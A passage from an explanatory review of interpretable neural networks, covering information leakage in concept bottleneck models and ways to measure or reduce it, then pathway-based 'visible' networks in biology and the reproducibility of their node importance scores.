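The weight λ determines how much the concept loss counts toward the total loss. At λ = 1, a change that lowers the label loss by 0.01 reduces the total only if it raises the concept loss by less than 0.01. At λ = 0.01, the same change reduces the total even if the concept loss rises by 0.9, because that rise adds only 0.009. At λ = 0, the network is an ordinary classifier whose concept units are not trained to match their names.

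This is *joint* training. In *independent* training, the encoder learns from pictures and concept labels, while the label layer learns from the true concepts and receives the encoder's output only after both are trained. The label layer can therefore learn only how true concepts relate to classes. *Sequential* training finishes the encoder first and then trains the label layer on the encoder's predictions. The label layer can then use regularities in the encoder's exact values or mistakes, but it cannot change them. Joint training can both use these regularities and change them, because the label loss also adjusts the encoder.

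Two related methods do not use a strict bottleneck. *Concept whitening*, proposed by Chen, Bei and Rudin in 2020, replaces a normalisation layer inside an ordinary network. It rescales the activations and removes the correlations between units. The units remain uncorrelated under any rotation, so training can find the rotation in which pictures of acorns activate one unit most strongly and pictures of fins activate another. This directly addresses the rotation problem, but the layer also has unnamed units, which later layers can use.

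*Concept embeddings*, from 2022, give each concept a list of numbers instead of one. For every picture, the encoder produces a vector c⁺ for "acorn present", a vector c⁻ for "acorn absent" and a probability p. The label layer receives

p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

and a person intervenes by setting p to 1 or 0. Since the encoder computes both vectors from the picture, c⁺ can differ between two photographs that both show an acorn, and the label layer can use the difference.

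### How a correct concept can mislead

A single number per concept can also leak, meaning that it carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose the "bark" unit has an activation of 0.9 for maples and 0.6 for oaks. Both values are above the 0.5 threshold for "present", so the unit is right about every tree. But the label layer can compute 10 · bark − 7.5 as its score for maple over oak. This score is 1.5 for maples and −1.5 for oaks, which gives the correct species a probability of 0.82 in both cases.

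Because of this leakage, correcting a unit to its true value can make the network's prediction worse. If someone sets the unit to 1 because an oak has bark, the score rises to 2.5 and the network assigns "maple" a probability of 0.92.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss rewards the "bark" unit for making bark predictable, but has no term that excludes other information. They argue that, in the worst case, a unit could encode the entire picture and still meet the objective.

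The argument is strongest for units that pass on a logit, the unbounded score from which the network computes a probability. Logits of 5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, so the concept loss is nearly the same for both, while the label layer receives very different inputs. If the units pass on probabilities instead, the concept loss is 0.51 at an activation of 0.6 and only 0.11 at 0.9, so it discourages the pattern in the example. Whether this is enough to prevent the pattern depends on λ and on how much the pattern reduces the label loss.

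Logits also complicate corrections, because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. The usual workaround is to set the unit to the 95th percentile of its activations when the concept is present and to the 5th when it is absent. Almudévar and colleagues object that if the activation also encodes other things, the concept alone does not determine the right value.

### The experiment with two concepts

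Parisini and colleagues show leakage developing in an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least one of them is present. They compared the first concept's activations in three networks. One used independent training and rounded its concepts to 0 or 1 before the label layer. The other two used joint training, one with λ = 1 and the other with λ = 0.01.

In the rounded network, the concept activations before rounding were near 0 or 1, except for a group of uncertain predictions near 0.5. With λ = 1, the activations also varied with the label and the other concept, although concept accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was essentially the same. With λ = 0.01, the first concept's unit strongly predicted both the label and the second concept, and its activations were distributed more like the label than like its own concept. Corrections steadily improved the rounded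 network, but the networks with more leakage responded worse to them.

This probably happens because the label is still "yes" when only the second concept is present, so raising the first unit helps the label layer even though the first concept is absent. With a low λ, the penalty for doing so is small.

Parisini and colleagues compared jointly trained networks with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 on computer-generated pictures of 3D shapes. Both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first network still performed as well as a label layer trained on true concepts. The second scored 67 percentage points lower, at about 33%. Although its concept units had been correct by the usual measure, its answers depended on the exact activations of those units.

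Raising λ in their experiments reduced leakage only to a minimum for each type of network, and this minimum was higher for logits than for probabilities. Above a λ of about 10, networks often failed to learn the labels properly or leaked more. Leaving out concepts that the label requires increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a label layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. For example, if the label is the XOR of two concepts, no weighted sum of the true concepts can compute it, so joint training can reduce the label error by distorting the concept units until a weighted sum works.

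### What the measures detect

The easiest measure compares accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

max(model accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

If a network reaches an accuracy of 0.92 and no predictor could exceed 0.85 using only the true concepts, the network's leakage is 0.07. The additional correct answers must come from information that the concepts do not contain.

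Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the information itself. With y for the label, c for the true concepts and ĉ for the predicted ones, their measure is

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the quantities after the bar are known. The leakage is estimated with two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is the first classifier's average cross-entropy minus the second's. If the first always gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and the second always gives it 0.8, the estimated leakage is 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47.

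Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 input features and 50 or 200 concepts. Some features determined the true concepts, and the others leaked into the "predicted" concepts and affected the label. As the researchers moved features from the second group to the first, the true leakage fell, and the estimate fell with it in nearly all configurations. The estimate fell most reliably with XGBoost, a classifier based on decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, so the experiment supports using the measure to rank levels of leakage more than it supports any single value. The main tests used constructed concept predictions, but a preliminary check on trained bottlenecks gave the expected pattern.

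Neither measure detects the leakage in the two-concept task. The true concepts fully determine the label there, so the best possible accuracy is 1 and no uncertainty remains once they are known. Both formulas therefore give zero, whatever the units contain. The first also gives zero for the shape network that collapsed to 33%. These measures can detect label information that is missing from the whole set of concepts, but not information that is in the wrong unit.

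Parisini and colleagues propose a score that can detect when a unit carries more information about the label than its concept does, because the score is computed for each unit separately. It is the share of uncertainty about the label that the unit's activation removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. Suppose the label is whether at least one of two independent concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time. Knowing one concept then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the label. A unit that had become a copy of the label would remove 100%, so its score would be 0.62. A companion score measures how much more information the units carry about one another than the true concepts do.

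The label score correlated with the accuracy that a network lost when people supplied the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, and it was 0.72 for photographs of birds. The score is therefore a useful warning sign, though it wouldn't replace a test with corrected concepts.

### Reducing leakage

Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 removes differences such as 0.9 versus 0.6. But if the label layer learns from the encoder's predictions, the encoder can still pass on information through its mistakes, for instance by predicting a fin for certain oaks. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that also found leakage in rounded concepts, though less than in unrounded ones.

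Almudévar and colleagues add a training penalty on everything in a unit's activation that its concept does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. If a maple and an oak both have bark, activations of 2 and 4 for that concept would each be penalised, while 3 for both would not. The researchers also add random noise to the activations during training, which makes small differences hard for the network to use. Because the targets are fixed, a person correcting a unit knows what value to give it. However, a network that satisfies the penalty cannot make up for missing concepts, so its accuracy has to fall if the concept set is incomplete.

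Kalampalikis and colleagues instead build in knowledge of which concepts bear on which labels. Their network, CREAM, has two grids of zeros and ones, one for links between concepts and one for links from concepts to labels. A zero removes the corresponding link. In Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten classes, the concept "tops" links to the labels T-shirt, pullover and shirt. The concept "clothes" helps to predict "tops" but has no direct link to any label. When concepts exclude one another, such as "clothes" and "goods", the probabilities the network assigns to them must add up to one.

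One version of the task has only eight concepts, and they cannot tell a T-shirt from a shirt. From the true concepts, a classifier reaches 60.00%. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached 91.19%, a leakage of about 31 percentage points, and its accuracy fell towards 60% as the researchers corrected its concepts. They then tried the two kinds of links separately:

| Knowledge built into the network | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Leakage (points) |
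|---|---|---|---|
| Links between concepts | 90.28% | 96.38% | 30.28 |
| Links between concepts, with exclusive groups | 67.60% | 98.53% | 7.60 |
| Links from concepts to labels | 57.31% | 99.06% | 0 |
| Both kinds of links | 57.41% | 99.04% | 0 |

The links from concepts to labels account for most of the gain in interpretability. They make the T-shirt output depend on "tops" alone, whereas without them it can use small variations in every concept, including "shoes". The injected knowledge makes the network's calculation easier to follow here, since a person only has to check one concept to see why the network gave "T-shirt" a high score.

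The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. The networks score below the 60% limit, so the formula would give zero even if a few of their correct answers came from leakage. Leakage is also still possible with the links in place, because the "tops" unit could take different values for T-shirts and shirts. Finally, the comparison removes the true links but doesn't test false ones, so a similar number of arbitrary links might also have reduced leakage, though presumably with a greater loss of accuracy.

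To recover the lost accuracy, Kalampalikis and colleagues add a side-channel that gives each class one extra number computed directly from the picture. During training they switch the whole channel off at random, so the network learns to use the concepts where it can. Accuracy rises to 92.43%, close to the 92.68% of an ordinary classifier.

The researchers measure how much the concepts still matter by dividing the concepts' contribution to predictive performance by the combined contribution of both channels. If the concepts contributed 0.6 and the extra channel 0.4, the result would be 0.6, which is above the required minimum of 0.5. The extra channel's numbers varied strongly for classes such as "T-shirt" and "shirt", which the concepts cannot separate, and were almost constant for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts can separate. Readers can therefore tell which classes the named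 concepts don't fully explain, although what the extra channel detects in a shirt remains unknown.

### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every property that a task will need. A network that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" must either get information about scales from somewhere else or make avoidable mistakes. If people will only use a network that is accurate, they will often not use a bottleneck without leakage.

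He calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts lack for predicting the label, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the concept layer that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a second label loss, calculated with all the concept units set to their true values. The label layer then learns to use correct concepts, and the rest of the concept layer learns what they leave out. He proves that minimising this loss maximises the useful extra information, assuming that correcting a concept changes only that concept's part of the layer. He doesn't prove that training satisfies this assumption, but argues that networks tend towards simple solutions and that this is one of them.

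His main example deliberately has a large opening for leakage. The network must identify 200 bird species from photographs. Its label layer receives 22 activations trained on named concepts, a subset of the 112 in the usual version of the task, and 500 further activations with no concept training. He compares it with an independently trained bottleneck that has only the 22 concepts:

| | 22 concepts | 22 concepts and 500 free activations |
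|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept score (ROC-AUC) | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The concept score is the probability that a unit ranks a photograph with the concept above one without it. The larger network is almost as good at recognising the concepts and far better at recognising the birds. It also responds well to corrections, with a larger area under the curve of accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. A network of the same design trained without the additional loss hardly responds to corrections, so the failure that critics attribute to leakage came at least partly from how they trained such networks.

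Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest label-layer weights for each species in both networks. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the larger network had 522 activations. Two bottlenecks with only the 22 concepts, trained from different random starts, shared 4.45. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.01. He asks why a leaky network with nearly the same concept weights as the small bottleneck shouldn't count as interpretable if the small bottleneck does.

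The challenge is fair, because many papers say that leakage destroys interpretability without specifying what they would measure. But transparency is specific enough to test. It is the degree to which a person can tell what a decision depended on by reading the named parts, and none of his measures tests it.

The concept score uses only the 22 named units, so it would be the same even if the label layer ignored them. The response to corrections shows that the named concepts influence the answer, but not how much other information does. This response can even improve as hidden information increases. After several corrections, the larger network was more accurate than the small one with all its concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga himself takes this as a sign that the larger network uses leaked information.

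Concept embeddings have a similar problem. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, correcting a concept replaced its vector with one that carried more information about the label. A correction can therefore help by adding label information along with the concept.

The overlap of the largest weights is the most relevant of the measures, but it ignores the combined effect of many small weights. Suppose the five largest weights belong to named concepts, each with a weight of 2 and an activation of 1, so they add 10 to the score for a species. If 200 of the free activations have weights of 0.1 and activations of 1, they add 20. Two thirds of the score then comes from unnamed sources, even though the overlap is perfect. The free activations also have no fixed scale. The network could make one of them ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller without changing any answers,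 and the weight would rank lower.

A more direct test would keep the 22 concept activations for a photograph and replace the other 500 with those from a different bird. If the predicted label usually stayed the same, the decision would depend mostly on the concepts. The gain of nearly 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the label would often change. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the standard measures may not detect whether the label layer uses concepts as an expert would.

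His last argument is that a bottleneck without leakage gives no better explanations when concepts are missing, because its explanations are incomplete too. This conflates two kinds of incompleteness. The small bottleneck's 22 concepts describe the birds incompletely, which is why it makes so many mistakes, but its answers depend only on those concepts. In the larger network, the concepts incompletely describe both the birds and how the network calculates its answers.

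Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its named concepts include tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks. They don't include whether the cancer has spread, but the network has learned to encode that information in them. A doctor who corrects the grade may therefore change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

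The defence of leaky networks shows that they can be accurate and respond sensibly to corrections, which may be enough for many uses. But unnamed activations make it harder to know why a network gave an answer. For that purpose, keeping them in a separate channel, where people can measure their contribution, seems better than leaving them mixed into the concepts.

### Concepts taken from the network itself

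Much of the pressure to leak comes from concepts that don't suit the task, so another option is to start with what a trained network already represents. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, build a bottleneck this way in four steps:

1. They take an ordinary trained classifier and fit a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden features. This is a small network that reproduces the features from a list of new activations, most of which are zero for any one picture. Ideally, each new activation stands for one concept.
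2. They show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate a candidate and ten that do not, and ask it for a short name that is not the name of a class.
3. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 pictures for each concept as showing it or not.
4. They train a new concept layer on these labels and a label layer with few nonzero weights on top of it.

The method takes its choice of concepts from the network, and their names and labels from outside it. It doesn't use the autoencoder's activations directly as the bottleneck, because each name is only a hypothesis about what the activation responds to.

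To compare bottlenecks fairly, De Santis and colleagues count the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of the product of its activation and weight. Unlike a ranking of weights, this count rises when many small contributions add up. The table gives accuracies with an average of five contributing concepts.

| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
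|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original classifier) | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| The classifier itself | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| A language model, with labels from an object detector | 69.12% | 64.55% | too costly |
| A language model, matched to the features through CLIP | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| CLIP's own features | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |

Concepts extracted from the classifier itself gave the best accuracy on every dataset. The last row also uses concepts extracted from a network, but that network is CLIP, a general model, so the benefit seems to come from using a network trained for the task. Some concepts suggested by language models were unsuitable, such as "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin.

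However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts' source, because the method with the object detector also used a different labeller. GPT-4.1 may be better at recognising medical features. The new bottleneck predicted its bird concepts with a ROC-AUC of 90.04%, against 62.03% for the method with the detector, but each was scored on its own concepts and its own automatic labels. A high score shows that the concepts are learnable and consistently labelled, but their names could still be wrong.

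De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concept names with random words. One existing method had labelled each concept only on pictures of the classes it was supposed to describe. With that method, random words matched the original classifier using one or two concepts per answer. A concept that is positive for only one species is practically a second label for that species, whatever its name. When the researchers had every concept labelled across all classes, accuracy dropped with both real and random words.

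Their own method was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when three to five concepts contributed, but about equally accurate with either when ten or more did. With enough units, a label layer can reconstruct the original features from almost any set of combinations, much as a linear probe can find a category that no unit represents. Keeping explanations short therefore limits leakage as well as making them easier to read, but De Santis and colleagues say some leakage remains, since random words still did far better than chance.

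Short explanations can be informative when they work. In one photograph, the network mistook a skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because the unit named "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" was active. Setting that unit to zero corrected the answer, so the answer did depend on it. But how the network gets from picture to concept is as opaque as in any other network, and De Santis and colleagues know of no systematic way to tell whether the unit detects the nests or something that usually occurs with them.

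## Building the network's connections from an ontology

A concept bottleneck needs labels for its concepts, but nobody can label most of what happens inside a living cell. Databases do, however, record which genes belong to which pathway (a set of molecules that act on one another to carry out a function). Designers can use these records to set a network's connections. Each hidden unit is named after a gene, protein or pathway and receives links only from the parts that the database lists for it, although training still determines what the unit computes.

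### From a rule to a unit

KBANN, the 1990 system that turned logical rules into units, set the weights as well as the links. For the rule "C if A and B", suppose the unit for C has a weight of 4 from each condition and a threshold of 6. Its activation is

σ(4A + 4B − 6), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If A and B both hold, the activation is σ(2) = 0.88. If only one holds, it is σ(−2) = 0.12, and if neither holds, it is about 0.002, so the unit computes its rule before any training. *M-CLANN* presents KBANN as a solution to the difficulty of choosing a network's architecture, which is a different aim from making a trained network readable.

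Training then changes the weights and thresholds to reduce the error in the network's final answers, whether or not each unit still follows its rule. Suppose many training examples meet only one condition, but their correct answer requires C. Each of these examples pushes the threshold down. If the threshold falls to 2 and both weights stay at 4, the activation is 0.88 when one condition holds, 0.998 when both do and 0.12 when neither does. The unit now computes "A or B", although its name and links have not changed.

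The new function may well be an improvement, because experts' rules can be wrong and data can correct them. But anyone who still reads the unit as "A and B" will misunderstand the network. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights would better preserve the rule, including any mistakes in it.

### Masks over the allowed links

Modern networks of this kind usually take only the links from the database and leave the weights to training. As in CREAM, the concept bottleneck for clothing pictures, a fixed table of zeros and ones determines which links exist. With this table, called a mask, a layer computes

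h = σ((M ⊙ W)x + b)

where x is the layer's input, W the weights, b a constant for each unit and M the mask. The symbol ⊙ means that the two tables are multiplied entry by entry. Suppose pathway P contains genes 1 and 2, so its row of the mask is (1, 1, 0). If its weights are (2, −1, 5), the mask turns them into (2, −1, 0), and gene 3 cannot affect P. Changing the 5 would not change any answer, so the gradient for that weight is zero and the link stays closed throughout training.

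Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on such networks, 46 of them about cancer. These papers usually call a named unit a node. Three of the best-known designs draw on different databases:

| Network | Source of the links | Input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCell (2018) | Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of cell parts and processes | A yeast cell's genotype | Growth |
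| Knowledge-primed network (2020) | Databases of signalling and gene regulation | Gene activity in single cells | Whether a receptor was stimulated |
| P-NET (2021) | Reactome, a hierarchy of pathways | Genetic changes in a tumour | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer |

DCell gives each Gene Ontology term six units instead of one. The term labels the six units as a group, so it doesn't identify what each unit represents.

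*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) describes the second design. In a T cell, a type of immune cell, a signal travels from a receptor on the surface through signalling proteins to transcription factors, which switch genes on and off. The network reverses this order. Measurements of gene activity feed into nodes for transcription factors, which feed into nodes for signalling proteins, and the last node predicts whether the receptor was stimulated. The network omits feedback loops, which are common in real cells, because the training method cannot handle cycles.

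The network's median ROC-AUC for this prediction was 0.984. Ordinary networks with the same number of nodes had medians between 0.948 and 0.985, and the best of them had 151 times as many links. The mask therefore caused little or no loss of accuracy here.

P-NET has nodes for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. Each gene node has three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or has lost copies. Some branches of Reactome are shorter than others, so P-NET fills the gaps with dummy nodes. Selby and colleagues point out that each dummy node applies another activation function, which loses or alters some information.

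According to the review, the intermediate layers of DCell and P-NET also contribute to the loss. In P-NET, each hidden layer has its own extra output. This trains a pathway's nodes more directly, but to predict metastasis rather than the state of the pathway, which a bottleneck's concept loss would target.

Many networks whose connections are built from an ontology are only partly "visible", meaning that only some of their hidden nodes have biological names. Of the 70 models whose designs Selby and colleagues tabulate, 35 also have fully connected hidden layers whose nodes have no such names. The designers often do not explain why they include these layers.

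### What a node's name records

A mask determines which inputs can reach a node, but not what the node computes from them. Suppose a node named "DNA repair" has links from two genes, and each input is 1 if the gene is mutated and 0 if it is not. Training could give the node any of these functions:

| Weights | Threshold | The node is active if |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 6 | both genes are mutated |
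| 4, 4 | 2 | at least one gene is mutated |
| 4, 0 | 2 | the first gene is mutated |
| 4, −4 | 2 | the first gene is mutated and the second is not |

All four networks have the same mask and the same name for the node. KBANN at least started from one of these functions. Selby and colleagues criticise current designs for using simplified links from genes to pathways that often ignore direction and regulation, such as whether a gene promotes or suppresses a process. Some designers allow only positive weights, which sets the direction but would be wrong for a gene that suppresses the pathway.

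A node's name is still informative. If only ten genes can reach a node, any influence it has on the network's answer must come from those ten. In Fortelny and Bock's network, most hidden nodes could receive information, directly or through other nodes, from only a small fraction of the measured genes. But a node near the output that can receive information from most of the genes is much less constrained by its links, even if its name sounds specific.

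Masks also reduce a problem with ordinary networks, where a unit may have no counterpart after retraining. The node for a given pathway has the same links each time, so researchers can at least compare it across runs. The exception is a pair of nodes with identical incoming and outgoing links, which could swap functions without changing the network's output.

A node's name can also wrongly imply that something was measured. The knowledge-primed network has a node for MAPK14, a signalling protein, but the network's input contains only gene activity. The training data did not include the protein's activity in any cell, so the accuracy of the final prediction cannot show whether the node tracks that activity.

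### Scoring the importance of nodes

Researchers usually calculate how important each node is to the trained network, rather than reading its activation for a single cell or patient, and treat the highest-scoring genes and pathways as candidates for further study. This works only if the scores reflect the data. Fortelny and Bock calculated their scores from the link weights and found three problems, which they studied in small simulated networks where they knew the right answer.

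The first was *low reproducibility*. Biological networks are redundant, so two nodes may carry the same information. If both have the value v and their weighted sum must be v, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 work just as well as 0.2 and 0.8. When Fortelny and Bock repeatedly trained a network with two redundant nodes, the nodes' importance scores had a correlation of −0.79 across runs, so which node appeared important depended on the run.

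Their remedy was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes for each example at each training step. A network that relies on one of the two nodes fails whenever that node is off, so training spreads the weight across both. The correlation rose to 0.99. In the T cell network, switching off 10% of the nodes raised the median correlation between repeated runs from 0.737 to 0.912, while the ROC-AUC fell only slightly, from 0.984 to 0.982.

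This makes the scores stable but doesn't establish which node matters. If the cell sends a signal through only one of two redundant proteins, a network with dropout will still tend to score both as important. Other designers prune redundant links instead. ParsVNN, for example, removed up to 90% of the genes and improved predictions on five datasets, according to Selby and colleagues. Pruning gives a shorter list, but if two nodes predict equally well, the data can't determine which one to keep.

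The second problem was that nodes' scores did not track their predictive power. Fortelny and Bock built a network in which three nodes each received several informative inputs and three others each received only one. After ordinary training, the scores did not separate the two groups. When they also applied dropout to the inputs, a node with one informative input became useless whenever that input was dropped, and the nodes with several received clearly higher scores.

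The third was a *bias from uneven connections*. They simulated a network in which node A had links to two lower nodes and node B to eight, and gave it control data in which every input predicted the answer equally well. B still scored higher than A. To correct for this, they trained one copy of the network on the real data and another on control data, then compared each node's two scores. The difference indicates whether a node matters more than its position alone would explain.

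The correction changed which nodes counted as important in the T cell results. The nodes for the T cell receptor and for ZAP70, a protein that helps pass on its signal, had the highest possible scores with both the real data and the control data, because everything in the network has to pass through them. Without the control, they would have looked like correct discoveries. After correction, the important nodes included MAPK14 and the NF-κB complex, which T cells are known to use when the receptor is stimulated.

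Elastic nets, random forests and the other standard methods that Fortelny and Bock tried did not identify the NF-κB and MAP kinase regulators. They find this reassuring because a protein can become more active without any change in the activity of its gene. The literature supports this explanation for well-studied proteins, but for an unfamiliar protein, the same disagreement between methods could mean that the network is wrong. Fortelny and Bock propose comparing the results with CRISPR screens, in which researchers disable genes and observe what happens.

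The agreement with known biology is also weaker evidence that the method works than it seems, because it was used to justify one of the method's settings. One of their arguments for a dropout rate of 10% is that it produced the strongest enrichment for proteins already known to take part in T cell signalling.

### Retraining P-NET and DTox

To check whether these problems were limited to one network, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) tested P-NET, which had been trained on data from 1,013 patients, in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*. P-NET scores its nodes with DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences in the output back through the network. They first reproduced the published scores, then trained the same network on the same data 50 more times, changing only the random starting weights.

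The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar scores, but for a significant number, the published score differed from the scores in the new runs. In layers 5 and 6, the most important node in the published network ranked second in the repeats. P-NET's interpretations were therefore partly reproducible, but a single run is not enough to tell which ones are.

DTox, a network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic, was much less stable. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained it 51 times on 500 compounds and calculated the importance of its nodes for 97 compounds that were active in a mitochondrial toxicity test. Correlations between the importance scores from different runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, where a strongly negative value means that nodes with high scores in one run tended to have low scores in the other.

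Averaging over many runs deals with this randomness but can't remove a bias that is the same in every run. To look for such a bias in P-NET, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained it 51 times on each of two kinds of artificial data.

For the first kind, *deterministic inputs*, they changed the data so that every gene was mutated and had extra copies in every patient with metastatic cancer, and was normal in every other patient. All genes were then perfect predictors, so no gene deserved a higher score than another. The network's predictions were almost perfect, as expected, but its nodes received clearly different scores, which were reproducible across runs. The most important nodes in the real network scored far higher with the real data than with the artificial data, but many other nodes scored as high or higher with the artificial data.

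The second kind had real genetic data but *shuffled labels*, with each patient randomly labelled as having primary or metastatic cancer. The network had nothing useful to learn, and its ROC-AUC on new patients was close to 0.5, the level of guessing. Even so, the importance scores were again reproducible and about as large as those from the real labels. Their correlation with the real network's scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the deterministic inputs.

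This result most undermines the usual way of interpreting these networks. A network that had learned nothing useful about metastasis still produced a stable ranking of genes and pathways, and that ranking resembled the one from the real network. Reproducibility is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting a ranking, because checking only for agreement between runs would not have exposed this one.

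The scores with real and with shuffled labels were both closely related to a node's reachability (the number of nodes from which information can get to it) and its betweenness (how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it). They were less closely related to its number of direct links, so P-NET's existing correction for direct links is not enough.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny then put the real and shuffled scores on a common scale, averaged each over the runs, and subtracted the shuffled average from the real one. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a high positive score, as did MDM4, whose role P-NET's developers had supported with laboratory experiments. The score for TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, fell below zero. Its high score in P-NET was therefore no evidence of importance, because it would have scored at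 least as high with meaningless labels. TP53 may still matter to metastasis, since a gene can be both well connected and important.

They checked the correction on four other sets of patients, with lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. It lowered the correlations between different cancers' importance scores from a range of 0.55 to 0.83 to a range of −0.02 to 0.47. This is what one would expect if the original scores mostly reflected the shared wiring. But subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations, and some of the lost similarity may have been real biology that the cancers share. The known role of the androgen receptor is better evidence that the corrected scores are meaningful, though this evidence concerns only one gene.

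Such checks were rare. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that, of 25 other models of this type, only one had been trained repeatedly and only one, DTox, had been compared with shuffled labels. The review by Selby and colleagues suggests that testing was still limited in 2025. Of its 86 papers, 54 compared their network with an ordinary neural network and only 22 with another biologically informed one. Few studies tested whether a different pathway database would change the results. The review concludes that no study had conclusively shown that node activations were both driven by the data and shaped by the injected knowledge.

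### Comparing nodes with what they are named after

Even a perfect importance score would show only how much a node matters to the network's predictions, not whether it represents the thing it is named after. Testing that requires measuring the thing itself. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, using networks that predict crop traits from DNA.

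One network predicted when maize plants would flower. The researchers had DNA markers, gene activity and flowering times for 693 varieties. They used a regression to select about 1,000 genes whose activity helped to predict flowering time, then linked each gene's node to the DNA markers that best predicted its activity. Each gene's node is a small fully connected network that produces one number. Once trained, the network needs only DNA, which is cheap to test. It ranked varieties by flowering time more accurately than GBLUP, a standard linear model, both overall and within most of the seven groups of maize.

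The selection of genes depended strongly on how the researchers split the data. A gene may therefore have no node because of an arbitrary split rather than because it is unimportant.

Kontolati and colleagues tested which nodes the predictions depended on by raising and lowering each node's value and measuring how much the predicted flowering time changed. This is a better test than a score based on weights, because it changes the activation directly. The test identified several genes that earlier studies had linked to flowering, including zcn8 and zap1. The values of many of the most influential nodes also correlated moderately or strongly with the measured activity of their genes, even though these measurements were not training targets.

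The correlations are less surprising than they first appear, because the researchers chose each node's markers because those markers predicted the activity of its gene. Many ways of combining them would therefore correlate with that activity. A fair baseline would be the same node with untrained or random weights. There were also exceptions, such as the zap1 node, which had the second-largest effect on the prediction but correlated only weakly with its gene's activity. The DNA markers linked to zap1 clearly mattered, but it would be a mistake to explain the prediction by saying that the gene was unusually active.

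For a second test, Kontolati and colleagues used a simulation of shoot branching in which they knew all the causes. The simulated genes affect four substances (auxin, sucrose, cytokinins and strigolactones), which together determine when a bud starts to grow. The network had the correct links and a node for each substance, but training used only the genes and the final time. After training on 1,994 simulated plants, the correlations between the nodes and the true amounts, ignoring their signs, were:

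| Node | Correlation with the true amount |
|---|---|
| Sucrose | 0.93 |
| Auxin | 0.88 |
| Cytokinins | 0.87 |
| Strigolactones | 0.15 |

The correct links were therefore enough for three of the four nodes to acquire roughly the intended meaning without any labels. The strigolactone node failed because differences in strigolactone had little effect on the bud in this simulation, so representing them would barely have helped the network predict the final time. The nodes that the prediction depends on are thus the most likely to represent what they are named after, which is encouraging for explanations of the network's decisions. But the test started from complete and correct knowledge of the links, which no pathway database provides for a real organism.

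Even for the successful nodes, the sign of the correlation changed randomly between training runs. A high value can mean little sucrose in one run because the next layer can reverse the sign and give the same answer. A node's scale is just as arbitrary. Kontolati and colleagues therefore do not treat the values as biological measurements. To find out whether a particular plant had a lot of sucrose, someone would first have to compare the node with real measurements.

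The researchers also added such measurements to training, using an extra loss term that rewards each node for correlating with the true amount of its substance. All four nodes then correlated strongly. This term plays the same role as the concept loss in a bottleneck. With small training sets, it also improved predictions, and having measurements for half of the plants worked nearly as well as having them for all. Having them for only 10% did not improve predictions. The term did not improve predictions for the real maize, and stricter versions that forced nodes to match the measurements made predictions worse.

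### Separating accuracy from interpretability

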